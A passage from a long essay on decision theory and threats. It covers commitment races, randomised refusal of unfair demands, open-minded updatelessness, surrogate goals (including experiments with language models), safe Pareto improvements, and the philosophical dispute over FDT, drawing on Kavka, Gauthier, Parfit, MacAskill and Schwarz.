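The same trade-off arises for conclusions that an agent reaches by reasoning. Omega could replace the coin in counterfactual mugging with whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent who works out the digit, and then considers only the case that is mathematically possible, won't pay when Omega asks. In a discussion with Soto, one participant proposed that agents should ignore their observations when choosing a policy but take all their calculations into account, so that they never have a reason to think less. The participant accepted that such agents would lose some money to an Omega that used pi. They would also give in to any threatener whose stubbornness they had deduced.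 Soto replied that other agents might not adopt the same rule if they could gain by exploiting those who did.

More intelligence may not solve the problem either. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a given opponent, but no easier to beat a copy of yourself. Likewise, agents who get better at coordinating may also get better at cheating each other. Soto thinks it less likely than not that superintelligences will be able to coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

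### Yudkowsky's reply and Dai's doubt

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He would reject unfair demands at random, just often enough to make them unprofitable. If someone in a $10 ultimatum game demands $6, and an equal split would be fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can't avoid this by committing to the demand sooner.

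Yudkowsky traces his view to the suspicion that led him to invent TDT. He doubted that two highly intelligent agents who understood each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He is equally suspicious of arguments that whoever commits first must get $9 of the $10, especially if they imply that the agent with less computing power should win.

Kokotajlo agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle such cases well. He is less confident that the AI systems people actually build will do so. They might start with CDT, EDT or ordinary game theory and get caught in a commitment race before they could adopt anything better.

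Dai is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and says he and others who worked on it got stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to generalise this into a decision theory, even an informal one. He finds it plausible that capable agents would simply race as cleverly as they could, or mix racing with trading.

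In reply, Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, and couldn't derive one from first principles. His example shows how a target could discourage one kind of demand, but he doesn't claim to have a theory that would lead every capable agent to the same policy.

### Rejecting unfair demands at random

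Yudkowsky's method can at least make disagreements less costly. Suppose the player who demands $6 sincerely believes it is his fair share and won't back down. The other player accepts about 5/6 of the time, so the first player gets about $5 on average and the second gets about $3.33. On average they waste about $1.67 of the $10. If the second player always rejected demands above $5, they would waste all of it.

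In the running example, if the target refuses just over one time in six, a stubborn threatener does the damage in about one meeting in six rather than in every one.

The threatener can randomise too, as in Schelling's lottery. If he follows through only slightly more than 10% of the time, she has to refuse about two times in three to make his threat unprofitable. If they both stick to these policies, he breaks even and she loses

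1/3 × $1,000 + 2/3 × 10% × $10,000 = $1,000

on average. He does the damage in about 7% of meetings.

Randomising thus makes a clash less damaging, but it doesn't settle whose idea of fairness should win. It also assumes that each side can estimate the other's losses, and that the threatener cares only about his average gain. A threatener might instead take offence at being refused one time in six, and commit to punishing refusal more severely. The target could respond with a further commitment, and the race would start again with more complicated policies.

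### Letting the prior change

Another fix changes what an updateless agent does when she discovers that her prior omitted something. Abram Demski, who defended this approach in 2024, considers an Omega that returns every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. A UDT agent pays every time because her prior still gives heads and tails equal weight. After a year she has paid $5,200 over one toss. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* explains that UDT works well in clearly defined problems to which the prior assigns high probability, but that in some senses it doesn't learn.

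In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent who has failed to think of some possibility. When it occurs to her, she asks what probability she should have given it at the start. She then follows the policy that looks best under this corrected prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. She doesn't otherwise update on what she has seen, so she remains updateless about possibilities she had already considered.

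One example is a game of Chicken between a driver and a predictor who moves first. The driver loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves while he dares (drives straight), and nothing if she dares while he swerves. She assumes that he will predict her policy and choose his best response, so she adopts the policy of always daring and expects him to swerve. But he dares, and she now realizes that some predictors might be "crazy", meaning that they dare whatever her policy is.

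Let c be the probability she thinks she should have given to meeting a crazy predictor. The policy of always daring loses 10 × c on average, because only a crazy predictor would crash into her. The policy of swerving when he dares loses 1, because then either kind of predictor dares. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10. This is the same 10% limit that applied to threateners who threaten regardless, because the losses are in the same proportion as in the running example. If she decides she should have thought both kinds equally likely, she swerves. A "closed-minded" agent would ignore the new possibility and keep daring.

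A normal predictor can exploit her open mind. If he foresees that seeing him dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, he dares. She then loses 1 to a predictor who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. In the running example, a target who had never thought of threateners who threaten regardless might start paying when the first unexpected threat arrived, which would give a calculating threatener a reason to send it.

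Macé and colleagues prove that no policy can always be both immune to this exploitation and optimal by the agent's corrected prior. They prefer to follow the corrected prior and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent. To stay immune, the agent would have to keep daring even when she believed she was probably facing a crazy predictor.

Their proposal assumes that the agent has a sensible way to assign probabilities to ideas that are new to her, but they don't specify one. They also acknowledge that she might have a reason to become closed-minded if other agents responded better to closed-minded agents, for instance because a fixed policy was easier to simulate. Open-minded agents would then be under the same pressure to commit early. The approach is still at an early stage. LessWrong's page on it, last edited in May 2026, lists three posts, the latest of them Demski's *Geometric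 UDT* from November 2025.

### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

The remaining repairs try to make a clash less harmful without settling who should give way. In one, which Tobias Baumann described in 2017, the target lets an AI agent deal with threats on her behalf and gives it a surrogate goal. She doesn't share this extra goal, which is chosen so that a threatener can threaten it instead of something she cares about.

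In the running example, the target could make her agent care exactly as much about preventing the threatener from burning $5,000 of his own money as about preventing the $10,000 of damage. He could then threaten to burn the money instead.

| | Threatener's result | How her agent values the outcome | Target's actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Agent refuses and he burns the money | −$5,000 | −$10,000 | $0 |

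With a surrogate goal, the agent is as likely to pay as before, and following through still costs the threatener $5,000, so his break-even chance of refusal remains one in six. But if neither side backs down, the target loses nothing. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) identifies two advantages over committing to refuse all threats: a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener, and the target can adopt one without first judging how strong her bargaining position is.

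Giving an agent a surrogate goal, such as preventing money from being burned, works only if the threatener believes that the agent cares as much about the burned money as about real damage. Even then, he has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The target could give him one by making her agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of real damage, but this could backfire if he didn't know about the surrogate goal or ignored it. A threatener who had only reasoned about her from a distance would have to work out which surrogate goal she had chosen, and she would have to work out that he had done so.

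Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals, in which they tried to give such a goal to language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the other version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. They wanted the model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had given in to the first.

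Simply explaining the surrogate goal to the model worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model first checks whether someone is threatening to burn money, then rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten threat without seeing the original or being told about surrogate goals. The separation helps because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. Further training on examples matched the original responses about as well but had larger side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed its choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while further training changed them by about 9.

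The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. By default, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. The experiments are good evidence that a model can respond to two kinds of threat in the same way. They provide little evidence about whether threateners would switch to the harmless kind, because no scenario included a threatener who could choose.

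### Improvements that both sides can accept

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this holds however the original conflict would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight a war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

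DiGiovanni and colleagues (2025) study programs that can read each other's code but can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. The first employer gets a payoff of 3 if they meet in slot 1 and 1 if they meet in slot 2, and the second employer's payoffs are reversed. If the assistants choose different slots, both employers get 0. Each employer expects the other to submit a program that insists on its employer's preferred slot but yields to any program that never yields. Each therefore submits a program that never yields, and they don't meet.

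Their remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise each side follows its original program. For example, both could specify that any clash over slots 1 and 2 should become a meeting in slot 3. Each employer then gets 1 instead of 0 without giving in to the other's demand.

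DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation never lowers a player's expected payoff under certain assumptions, mainly that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, players should also be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where each gets the lowest payoff they would receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each player. They also show that the theory can't guarantee more than this minimum.

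In the running example, the efficient outcomes range from no payment to a payment of $1,000. The threatener's lowest result in this range is $0 and the target's is −$1,000. Two players with stubborn policies could therefore agree that the target will destroy $1,000 of her own money and the threatener will do no damage. This wastes the $1,000 they were fighting over but avoids a combined loss of $15,000.

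But this particular agreement might encourage threats. If a clash costs the threatener nothing, he can never lose money by threatening regardless, however many targets refuse. The proofs take each player's beliefs about the other's program as given, so they don't cover a threatener who makes more threats because he foresees that clashes will cost him little. The surrogate goal avoids this problem because the threatener still loses $5,000 when the target's agent refuses.

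*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies players who can make binding agreements before a game begins. In one version of Chicken, the second player has a third option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and her 0. She would never concede in the ordinary game, because swerving is always better for her.

The players agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will determine what they do. If only the first player writes "dare", he dares, she swerves, and he gives her 3 of his payoff of 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Similar arrangements cover the other cases.

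| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The agreement turns every payoff v into 0.5 × v + 2.5. This preserves each player's preferences among outcomes and gambles over them, so they should play the new game as they would have played the old one. No outcome is worse for either player than it was before, so they can accept the agreement even if each is sure that the other would have swerved.

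Some games allow no such improvement unless an outsider takes part. Consider Chicken with the same payoffs but without the option to concede. Before the game, the players could sell a security and share the price. They agree that if both write "dare", they will avoid the crash but pay 24 to whoever holds the security, so that each still ends up with −9. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the security is worth 24/36 = 2/3 on average. Anyone who thinks both players might write "dare" should be willing to pay something for the security, and the players keep that money whatever happens.

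To test how often safe improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements much more common and larger than under earlier methods. But a game may have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make such disagreements harder to resolve, because they can shift gains from one player to the other. Each player would then have a reason to commit early to the improvement that favours her. Players who never communicate would also have to settle on the same improvement by reasoning alone.

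## Whether the act is rational or only the disposition

When a blackmailer's letter arrives by mistake, an FDT agent with a policy of refusing to pay loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Many philosophers accept the calculation that favors her policy but still think she should pay. They hold that it can be worth being the kind of agent who refuses to give in to threats, or who carries out her own, even though refusing or retaliating is irrational at the time.

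### Intending what one will have no reason to do

This objection is older than the acausal decision theories and comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, as Kroon recounts in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, an influential school of strategists held that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but that seriously threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons if others used theirs could be entirely rational.

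In 1978, Gregory Kavka imagined someone who can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate, although retaliating after the attack would kill innocent people and achieve nothing. It seems right to form the intention but wrong to act on it. A rational and decent person who sees this can't form the intention, because she knows she wouldn't act on it. To form it, she would first have to make herself less rational or less decent.

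Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, has the same structure but doesn't involve war. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will reach her account in the morning, before the time comes to drink. She is free to change her mind. The rules forbid hypnosis, side bets and anything else that would give her another reason to drink.

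She knows tonight that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, so drinking can only make her ill. Kavka concluded that she can't win the million just by deciding to, because people can't intend to do what they know they will have good reason not to do.

If she would pay $1,000 to avoid a day's illness, her net gain is $999,000 if she intends to drink and does, $1,000,000 if she intends to drink but then doesn't, and nothing if she never intends to. Each figure is $1,000 less than its counterpart in the problem with two transparent boxes. If the scanner works by predicting whether she will drink, an FDT agent drinks, and because she knows she will, she has no trouble intending to.

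### Gauthier's farmers and Parfit's island

The philosopher David Gauthier thought it was a mistake to judge each act by its consequences alone. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from Hume about two farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. The farmer whose crops ripen a week earlier is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he is indifferent to his neighbour. Once she has helped him, helping her would only leave him worse off. He can't sincerely assure her that he will help, because he knows he will have sufficient reason not to. She is a good judge of sincerity, so they each harvest alone.

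Gauthier argued that the farmer has misjudged his reasons. The farmer can't give a sincere assurance while planning to break it, so his best option is to give it and honour it. Gauthier thought this reason for returning the help outweighs the effort of doing so. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he had called someone who reasons like this a constrained maximizer. She keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she would gain by breaking one. He thought this disposition benefits her because people can't reliably hide their intentions.

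Gauthier at first held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that the agent acquired for good reason. Parfit (2001) tested this view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* by imagining two people who live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One makes himself into someone who always fulfils his threats, and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb that would kill them both. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the other to keep the coconut and die.

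Gauthier accepted this conclusion for a time, but later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. By 1994 he defended honouring assurances but no longer defended carrying out failed threats. A farmer who returns the help is still better off than if he had never given his assurance. In the running example, a threatener who spends $5,000 after a refusal is worse off than if he had never made the threat. The revised test also permits the target to pay. If he threatens her despite her policy of refusing, keeping to the policy costs her $10,000, and she would have lost only $1,000 without it.

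Parfit thought the new test still went wrong. Suppose the islander's disposition to ignore threats had once saved his life. Acquiring it would then have benefited him overall, so under the test he should still keep the coconut and die. By the same reasoning, a threatener who had already collected $1,000 from each of ten targets would be $10,000 ahead, and should spend $5,000 punishing the eleventh. Parfit saw no reason why past benefits should commit anyone to a disaster now. A stricter test would require the disposition to be in the agent's interests at the time she acts, but under that test the farmer could leave for Florida as soon as his own crops were in.

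Parfit thought it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In an example from Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats no longer work on him. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit found it very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was.

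David Lewis had made the same distinction about deterrence. He agreed that intending to retaliate could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and the acts are unwelcome side-effects.

That reply works best when the other party responds to something separate from the act, as the robber responds to the drug. A predictor who accurately models what the agent will do when threatened responds to the reasoning that produces the act, so an agent who would pay can't have the protection. Parfit could still say that once the prediction has been made, refusing to pay can only do harm.

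### A bomb in plain view

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) illustrates the harm vividly with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the predictor expected her to take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. A note says the prediction was "right". The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to her choice.

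CDT and EDT agents pay $100 and live. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns. Let H be the amount of money that would be as bad for her to lose as her life. Before the prediction, the average costs of the two policies are:

- **Take the left box.** H / 10²⁴
- **Take the right box.** Almost exactly $100

Taking the left box is the better policy unless H is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If she values her life at $10 million, that holds as long as the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 cases.

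The same comparison applies to a threat with a demand of $100 and a harm of H. Someone with a policy of refusing whom a threatener has misjudged is in the same position as the agent looking at the bomb. Anyone who finds it absurd to take the left box therefore has the same reason to think the person threatened should give in.

MacAskill supports his verdict with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what each of her options would bring should take the one that brings the most. She doesn't need to average over possible outcomes, because each option has only one.

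In a less dramatic case from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, an agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting his victims but not infallible, and the agent is certain that she will never face anything similar again. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone already being blackmailed, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

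*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, posted on the blog Bentham's Newsletter on 29 June 2026, restates the case against FDT. It draws heavily on MacAskill and Schwarz but adds an example. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes a person only if he predicts that, thirty years later, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. An FDT agent almost certainly wakes, and thirty years later she cuts off her leg. The example has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker but no driver who deserves the money, so it removes the moral reason that makes paying him seem natural.

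### Judging a bet by its odds

Abram Demski defended the FDT agent in comments on MacAskill's draft. He wrote that an agent who takes the left box is like a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The bet was not foolish just because the gambler now knows he lost. If 10²⁴ agents whose policy is to take the left box faced the problem, about one would burn and the others would each save $100.

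But the gambler has already placed his bet, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box. Demski answers that a decision problem should specify clearly how agents get into the situation, and that we should judge a policy by the probabilities in that description. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that an agent who takes the left box will almost never see a bomb there.

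MacAskill objected that judging by earlier probabilities gives absurd advice. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. By her earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice. Demski replied that her best policy, even by those beliefs, is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. A policy can respond to what the agent learns. Updatelessness changes her choice only when the response itself affects something else, such as a prediction.

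In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn argues that the agent decides twice, first in the predictor's model and then in her own head, and that Guaranteed Payoffs should apply to the first decision, when taking the left box almost certainly costs nothing. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends FDT by appealing to subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. Neither defence would persuade someone who thinks the agent makes only the second decision.

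Bomb may seem horrifying partly because of its numbers. One of Heighn's commenters pointed out that the note is far more likely to be lying than the predictor is to have made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. No real person could be that sure of the predictor's record. An FDT agent who valued her life at $10 million, and saw even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor was guessing at random, would take the right box. But this shows only that the case is unrealistic. The same question arises with less extreme odds in Schwarz's case of a blackmailer who asks for $1.

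### The agent who may be the predictor's model

Another defence is that the agent may not know whether the bomb is real. If the predictor simulated her, and the simulation also saw a bomb, she may be the simulation. In that case, taking the left box would lead the predictor to leave it empty, which would save the real agent $100. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader quotes a similar defence of refusing blackmail, in which the person receiving the letter may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, and her decision determines whether she is real or hypothetical.

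Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. The Bentham's Newsletter post stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't the simulation. It adds that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to save the original agent $100.

Even if she does care about the original, this defence doesn't always favour the left box. Suppose she counts the simulation and the real agent equally whenever each would see a bomb.

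- **She expects to take the left box.** A real agent like her would see a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation. Taking the left box saves the original $100 at almost no risk, and even a CDT agent takes it.
- **She expects to take the right box.** The real agent would also see a bomb, so she is as likely to be real as simulated. Taking the left box gives her an even chance of burning, so she takes the right one.

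Either expectation confirms itself. The possibility of being a simulation can therefore reassure an agent who is already disposed to take the left box, but it gives an agent who isn't no reason to take it. It also doesn't help if the predictor works from the agent's records without simulating her.

A further difficulty for UDT, noticed by a commenter under MacAskill's post, is that it can't represent a purely selfish agent, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Such an agent would reason that if she is a simulation that ends when she chooses, her choice doesn't matter to her, and if she is real, she should take the right box. Another commenter defended the disposition to take the left box, since even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to it before opening her eyes. The first replied that she had not bound herself,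 so the act of taking the right box was rational for her.

### Which problems are a fair test

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more utility, but whether they do depends on whom one compares. Among people who have received Schwarz's blackmail letter, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. Refusers can do better if the comparison also includes people who never receive a letter because they would refuse to pay. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would make the second comparison, but denies that this settles which act is rational.

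MacAskill draws a related distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for judging acts, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing them. Checkmate decides who wins a chess game, but a player does better by following rough rules, such as not bringing out her queen too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. He argues that CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness, while most of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims are about which decision procedure would be best to run, so they are comparing answers to different questions.

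Even as a claim about procedures, the argument depends on the world the agent lives in. MacAskill mentions a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, because the outcome depends on which theory the agent follows and not only on how she behaves in the problem.

Schwarz's Procreation case tests that exclusion. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent has none and lives better.

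Heighn calls the case unfair because it fixes the father's theory as FDT. This is a good reply, since the same behaviour has different results depending on the son's theory. A childless CDT agent exists because his father's reasoning doesn't match his own, while an FDT agent who reasoned his way to childlessness probably would not exist. In Heighn's fair version, the father followed the same theory as the son, so FDT agents exist and are miserable, and CDT agents probably don't exist.

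Heighn also describes a reversed case in which the father followed CDT, and claims that FDT agents would then live happily while CDT agents would not exist. This is mistaken, because a father who followed CDT would probably have had no children, whichever theory a son would have followed.

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* presents a harder case for FDT's defenders, called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills the opaque box only if she finds that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but someone who would have taken one box in the original gets $1,000, while someone who would have taken both gets $1,001,000.

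With perfect predictors, being a one-boxer gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge, so it pays only if the original is at least slightly more common. The Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, since the outcome depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no good reason for the distinction, because each demon rewards a disposition. Causal decision theorists can add that even the original isn't fair by their standard, since the payoff depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

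One of Schwarz's commenters argued that the original Newcomb's problem is much more common in real life. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging whether she would take advantage of them, and they rarely reward untrustworthiness. Schwarz replied that these cases may look like Newcomb's problem only if one assumes that people want nothing except money or comfort, whereas real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other.

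The commenter's point supports a disposition to be trustworthy, and similar reasoning supports a disposition to refuse threats where threateners can recognise refusers. But this reasoning depends on which predictors exist. Demski pointed to a setting where no such facts are needed, a one-player game in which every move, chance event and observation appears on a tree. An unfair problem can't appear on such a tree, because the tree has no place for the player's decision theory. An agent following UDT picks the plan with the highest expected value from the start, whether or not it also looks best at each later point, so UDT is optimal in such a game by that standard. The critics object that a rational agent should use a different standard at the later points.

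### Theories that advise their own replacement

A theory is reflectively stable if an agent who follows it would not choose to replace it with another. CDT is not reflectively stable, since a CDT agent who hears about Newcomb's problem in time would pay up to $979,000 to be bound to one box. Demski observed that CDT and EDT agents would both choose FDT over their own theory for many future problems, while an FDT agent would keep hers. It seems strange to call a theory correct if following it leads an agent to abandon it.

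Gauthier argued that the ordinary theory of self-interest recommends believing his theory, so his theory is true. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing. The same objection applies to anyone who infers that FDT is true from the fact that CDT recommends adopting it.

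Parfit added that useful beliefs can be false. A demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. That belief would be worth acquiring, but it would still be false.

Defenders of FDT can answer that the demon rewards the belief itself, whereas a predictor in a fair problem rewards what the agent will do. The argument from stability then depends on the dispute over fairness. It is also weaker than it sounds, because a CDT agent would not switch to FDT. Like the AI trader in retro blackmail, she would adopt a rule that accounts only for predictors who examine her after the change. And an FDT agent would abandon FDT in MacAskill's world, where people burn its followers. Still, the argument gives designers a good reason not to choose plain CDT for an agent that will face predictors.

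### Commitment instead of choice

Perhaps both sides can be right. A July 2026 LessWrong post proposed that we stop treating the acausal theories as accounts of rational choice and call the subject "commitment theory". On this view, an agent resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When she later faces a bomb or a blackmailer, she keeps that resolution and can admit that the act is irrational.

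MacAskill had drawn a similar distinction in 2019, in a view he called global CDT. On this view, an agent judges acts, characters, rules and everything else separately, each by its causal expected value. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

Both proposals reflect the view, which nearly everyone shares, that an agent who can make herself a refuser before a threatener predicts her behaviour should do so if she can expect to do better by refusing. Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents would have the power to bind themselves, but compares an agent who has used it to an automaton carrying out a plan, since she no longer decides anything. On this view, a rational agent might end up taking one box even though nobody could rationally decide to.

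The commitment reading needs an account of how a mere resolution can bind. An agent who resolves tonight to take the left box if she ever sees a bomb there is trying to form an intention like the one in the toxin puzzle, which Kavka thought impossible without some trick. The LessWrong post compares the resolution to deciding at night to get up early, which often works even though getting up is unpleasant. But in the morning, someone who made that decision usually still has a reason to get up. The post leaves open the empirical question of whether anyone could keep the resolution about the bomb when her life was at stake.

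The commitment reading also has a difficulty with timing. A commitment that the agent makes after the prediction can't causally affect it, so it protects her only from later predictions. FDT gives the same advice whether or not she ever made a commitment. To match that advice in every case, the commitment reading must require her to act on a commitment she would have made if she had thought of it in time. Someone who doesn't already accept FDT may reasonably ask why she should act on a commitment she never made.

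### Threats between agents who are not bound

The table shows what each view recommends once a threat has gone wrong, assuming that refusing and following through were each the best policy beforehand.

| View | Target who has received a threat | Threatener whose target has refused |
|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Pay | Let it go |
| Gauthier's early view | Refuse, if she had good reason to become a refuser | Follow through, if he had good reason to become a threat-fulfiller |
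| FDT and UDT | Refuse | Follow through |
| Commitment reading | Refuse, if she has committed to it | Follow through, if he has committed to it |

If only the disposition is rational, a target or threatener who never acquired it has no reason to act as though bound. This matters most when the threatener comes into existence after the target has complied or refused, because no commitment he makes then can causally influence her. He would follow through only if he came into existence with the disposition, or if he accepted FDT's account of what someone without the disposition should do.

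The target is in a better position because she can commit to refusing before a future threatener studies her. Suppose he will examine her record next year and predict with 99% accuracy whether she would pay. In the running example, refusing then costs her $890 less on average than paying. Even a CDT target would spend up to $890 now to bind herself to refuse, since her commitment would causally affect what he finds.

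The target and the threatener could also get their dispositions from ordinary motives. Schwarz suggests that a CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer, which makes refusing the rational act for her. In the running example, the target would have to value not giving in at more than $9,000, and the threatener would have to value revenge at more than $5,000. The threatener would then be giving what Schelling calls a warning, because he would want to do the damage when the time came.

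FDT agents have no such guarantee. What they should do depends on how the other party predicts their behavior, and MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting don't involve anything like the agent's reasoning. Suppose a threatener targets Scots because they usually pay. On the most natural reading of FDT, one Scot's decision doesn't determine what the threatener expects of Scots in general, so she should pay, just as a CDT agent would. Demski replied that her decision might be linked to those of some other Scots, such as a tenth of them who grew up with the same fairy tale, though the link might be too weak to change the prediction.

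MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". The Bentham's Newsletter post concludes from such problems that FDT gives no definite advice in any standard case. This goes too far when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, but it is a serious worry when a threatener has only a rough idea of her.

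A threatener who is disposed to follow through is dangerous whether or not his act is rational. The islander who keeps the coconut dies even if setting off the bomb was irrational. The dispute affects what a target can infer about someone she has never observed. If FDT is the correct theory of rational choice, she can expect a perfectly rational threatener to follow through whenever that was his best policy. But if only the disposition can be rational, she can't infer this from his rationality, and she needs evidence about how he came to be the way he is.
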